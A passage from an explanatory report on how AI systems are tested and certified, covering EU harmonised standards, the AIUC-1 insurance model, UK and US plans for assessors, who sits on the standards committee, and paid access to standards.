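The certificate also does not satisfy the AI Act. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system and decided that it could not, because it found "foundational differences" in how the two understand risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risk to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. This difference led the Commission to request a new standard, which became EN 18286.

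A contract can be much more specific than a certificate. The bank could require the chatbot to meet the stricter criterion described earlier and to pass again after every update. If it failed, the bank could refuse to pay the supplier. The bank can enforce such a contract quickly, but outsiders harmed by the chatbot have no say in it.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer's interest

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with AIUC-1, its 2025 standard for AI agents. Auditors check a company's controls, testers attack the agent, and the results help an insurer decide whether to cover the company against the agent's mistakes.

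Suppose 2% of companies with untested agents make a £1 million claim each year, compared with 1% of companies with certified agents. Before its own costs and profit, the insurer would have to charge:

- untested: 0.02 × £1,000,000 = £20,000
- certified: 0.01 × £1,000,000 = £10,000

If the certificate doesn't halve the number of claims, the insurer will lose money on the discount. ISTQB loses nothing directly when a certified tester misses a defect, and a standards committee loses nothing when its standard fails. An insurer therefore has a stronger reason than either to find out whether testing works, and its claims records could eventually provide evidence that the field lacks.

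Insurers have less incentive to prevent rare disasters. If a policy pays out no more than £50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs £50 million or £1 trillion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that would prevent only the larger one. It also has no reason to count harms that never lead to a claim, such as debt advice that a customer doesn't realise was bad. New kinds of AI agent have no claims history, so insurers' first prices are partly guesses.

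### Britain's plan to certify assessors

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its government has focused on the people who assess AI systems. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. Third-party assurance means that someone other than a system's developer or user assesses it.

The department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms they work for. It favoured starting with individuals, because the standards needed for the other two were still immature. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, as the basis for a professional scheme. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

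An exam would face the same difficulty as CT-AI while testing methods are changing. A register of assessors is more promising because it could require members to disclose who pays them and remove anyone who hides a bad result, without specifying how many prompts a red team should send. But a company could still hire an unregistered assessor unless public buyers or regulators refused to accept that assessor's work.

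In 2026, the European committee published EN 18274, a standard that sets competence requirements for AI ethicists. Luxembourg's list of the committee's main standards includes nothing similar for AI testers.

### American drafts and the dispute over licences

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, writes influential guidance but doesn't regulate AI. In 2025 it began piloting "zero drafts", early texts for private standards bodies to turn into voluntary standards. That July, it published an outline for comment of a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Starting from a draft could save a standards committee months of work, and it gives NIST's terms and categories an early advantage over alternatives.

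Whether the state should approve evaluators is a harder question for American legislators. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have resembled Europe's presumption of conformity. A bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026 did not require evaluators to have a licence.

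The case for licensing evaluators is that a developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can hire someone more agreeable next year. If only licensed evaluators counted, and the government could withdraw a licence for careless or dishonest work, an evaluator would risk its licence by being too lenient.

However, very few people can test whether a leading model deceives people or helps with weapons, and a licensing board would have to decide what they need to know. A board that copied an existing syllabus might exclude a brilliant researcher who had never sat the exam and admit a tester who had never attacked a model. The evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed even in older occupations. A licence that required only independence, with rules on shareholdings, payment and the disclosure of redactions, would avoid most of this problem and exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest,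 but it would not exclude incompetent ones.

### Who sits on the committee

Unlike legislators, the people who write Europe's AI standards do not have to face voters. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation found 143 people who claimed online to take part in JTC 21, the committee writing those standards. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the group. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

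The Commission disputes this account. It cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

Neither count is very reliable. The first includes only people who mention the committee online, and consultants looking for clients have a reason to do so. The second depends on who answered and on what "independent" means, since a self-employed consultant might count as independent in one survey and as a consultant in the other. An official list of affiliations would resolve this, but the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it has no record of their other affiliations.

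A headcount also doesn't fully show who has influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

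Groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses also have some influence. The EU pays them to take part in standard-setting, and the small-business group leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The Commission argues, reasonably, that people who build AI systems know things that drafters need to know. That justifies asking them whether a test is practical, but it is a weaker reason to let them help decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

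*Standardised bias?* describes the resulting dilemma for standards bodies. They can answer such questions themselves, although they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with conflicting interests. Such agreement may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman. In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

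### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies earn money by selling copies of their standards. iTeh Standards sells EN 18286 as a download (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), although the standard now has legal effect.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them. A debt adviser who wants to know what the bank has to do should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission instead of buying it.

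The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court's ruling took no position on documents from the drafting process. In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts, agendas and minutes can stay confidential. The public therefore gains a right to a standard's text only when it is too late to change that version. DIN sells copies of the draft on risk management from €173.40.

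The ruling also does not cover standards that get their force from contracts. If the bank promises its customers that it tests according to ISO/IEC 42119-2, they have to buy the specification to find out what that means.

### Slow revision

European standards take six years on average to develop, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies. Even four years is long for AI. A four-year project that began in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have finished in October 2026.

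A slow standards process has some advantages. A company designing a system for 2028 needs to know which rules it must meet, and a regulator can compare results over several years only if the test method stays the same. The national votes and public comments that take so long also make it harder for one company to weaken a test quietly.

A harmonised standard could keep the rules for reporting results stable, which is where stability helps most. It could also require companies to update the attacks they use in testing, without listing those attacks itself.

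The best argument for harmonised standards is that they make the law easier to enforce, but this is also why bad ones are a concern. With a good standard, a regulator who thinks the loan model is unfair can point to a test the bank failed or never ran, instead of arguing in court about what a broad legal phrase requires. But if the standard overlooks a kind of unfairness, the bank can cite the standard in its defence. EU governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a referenced standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it, but someone first has to notice the harm and trace it to a gap in the text.
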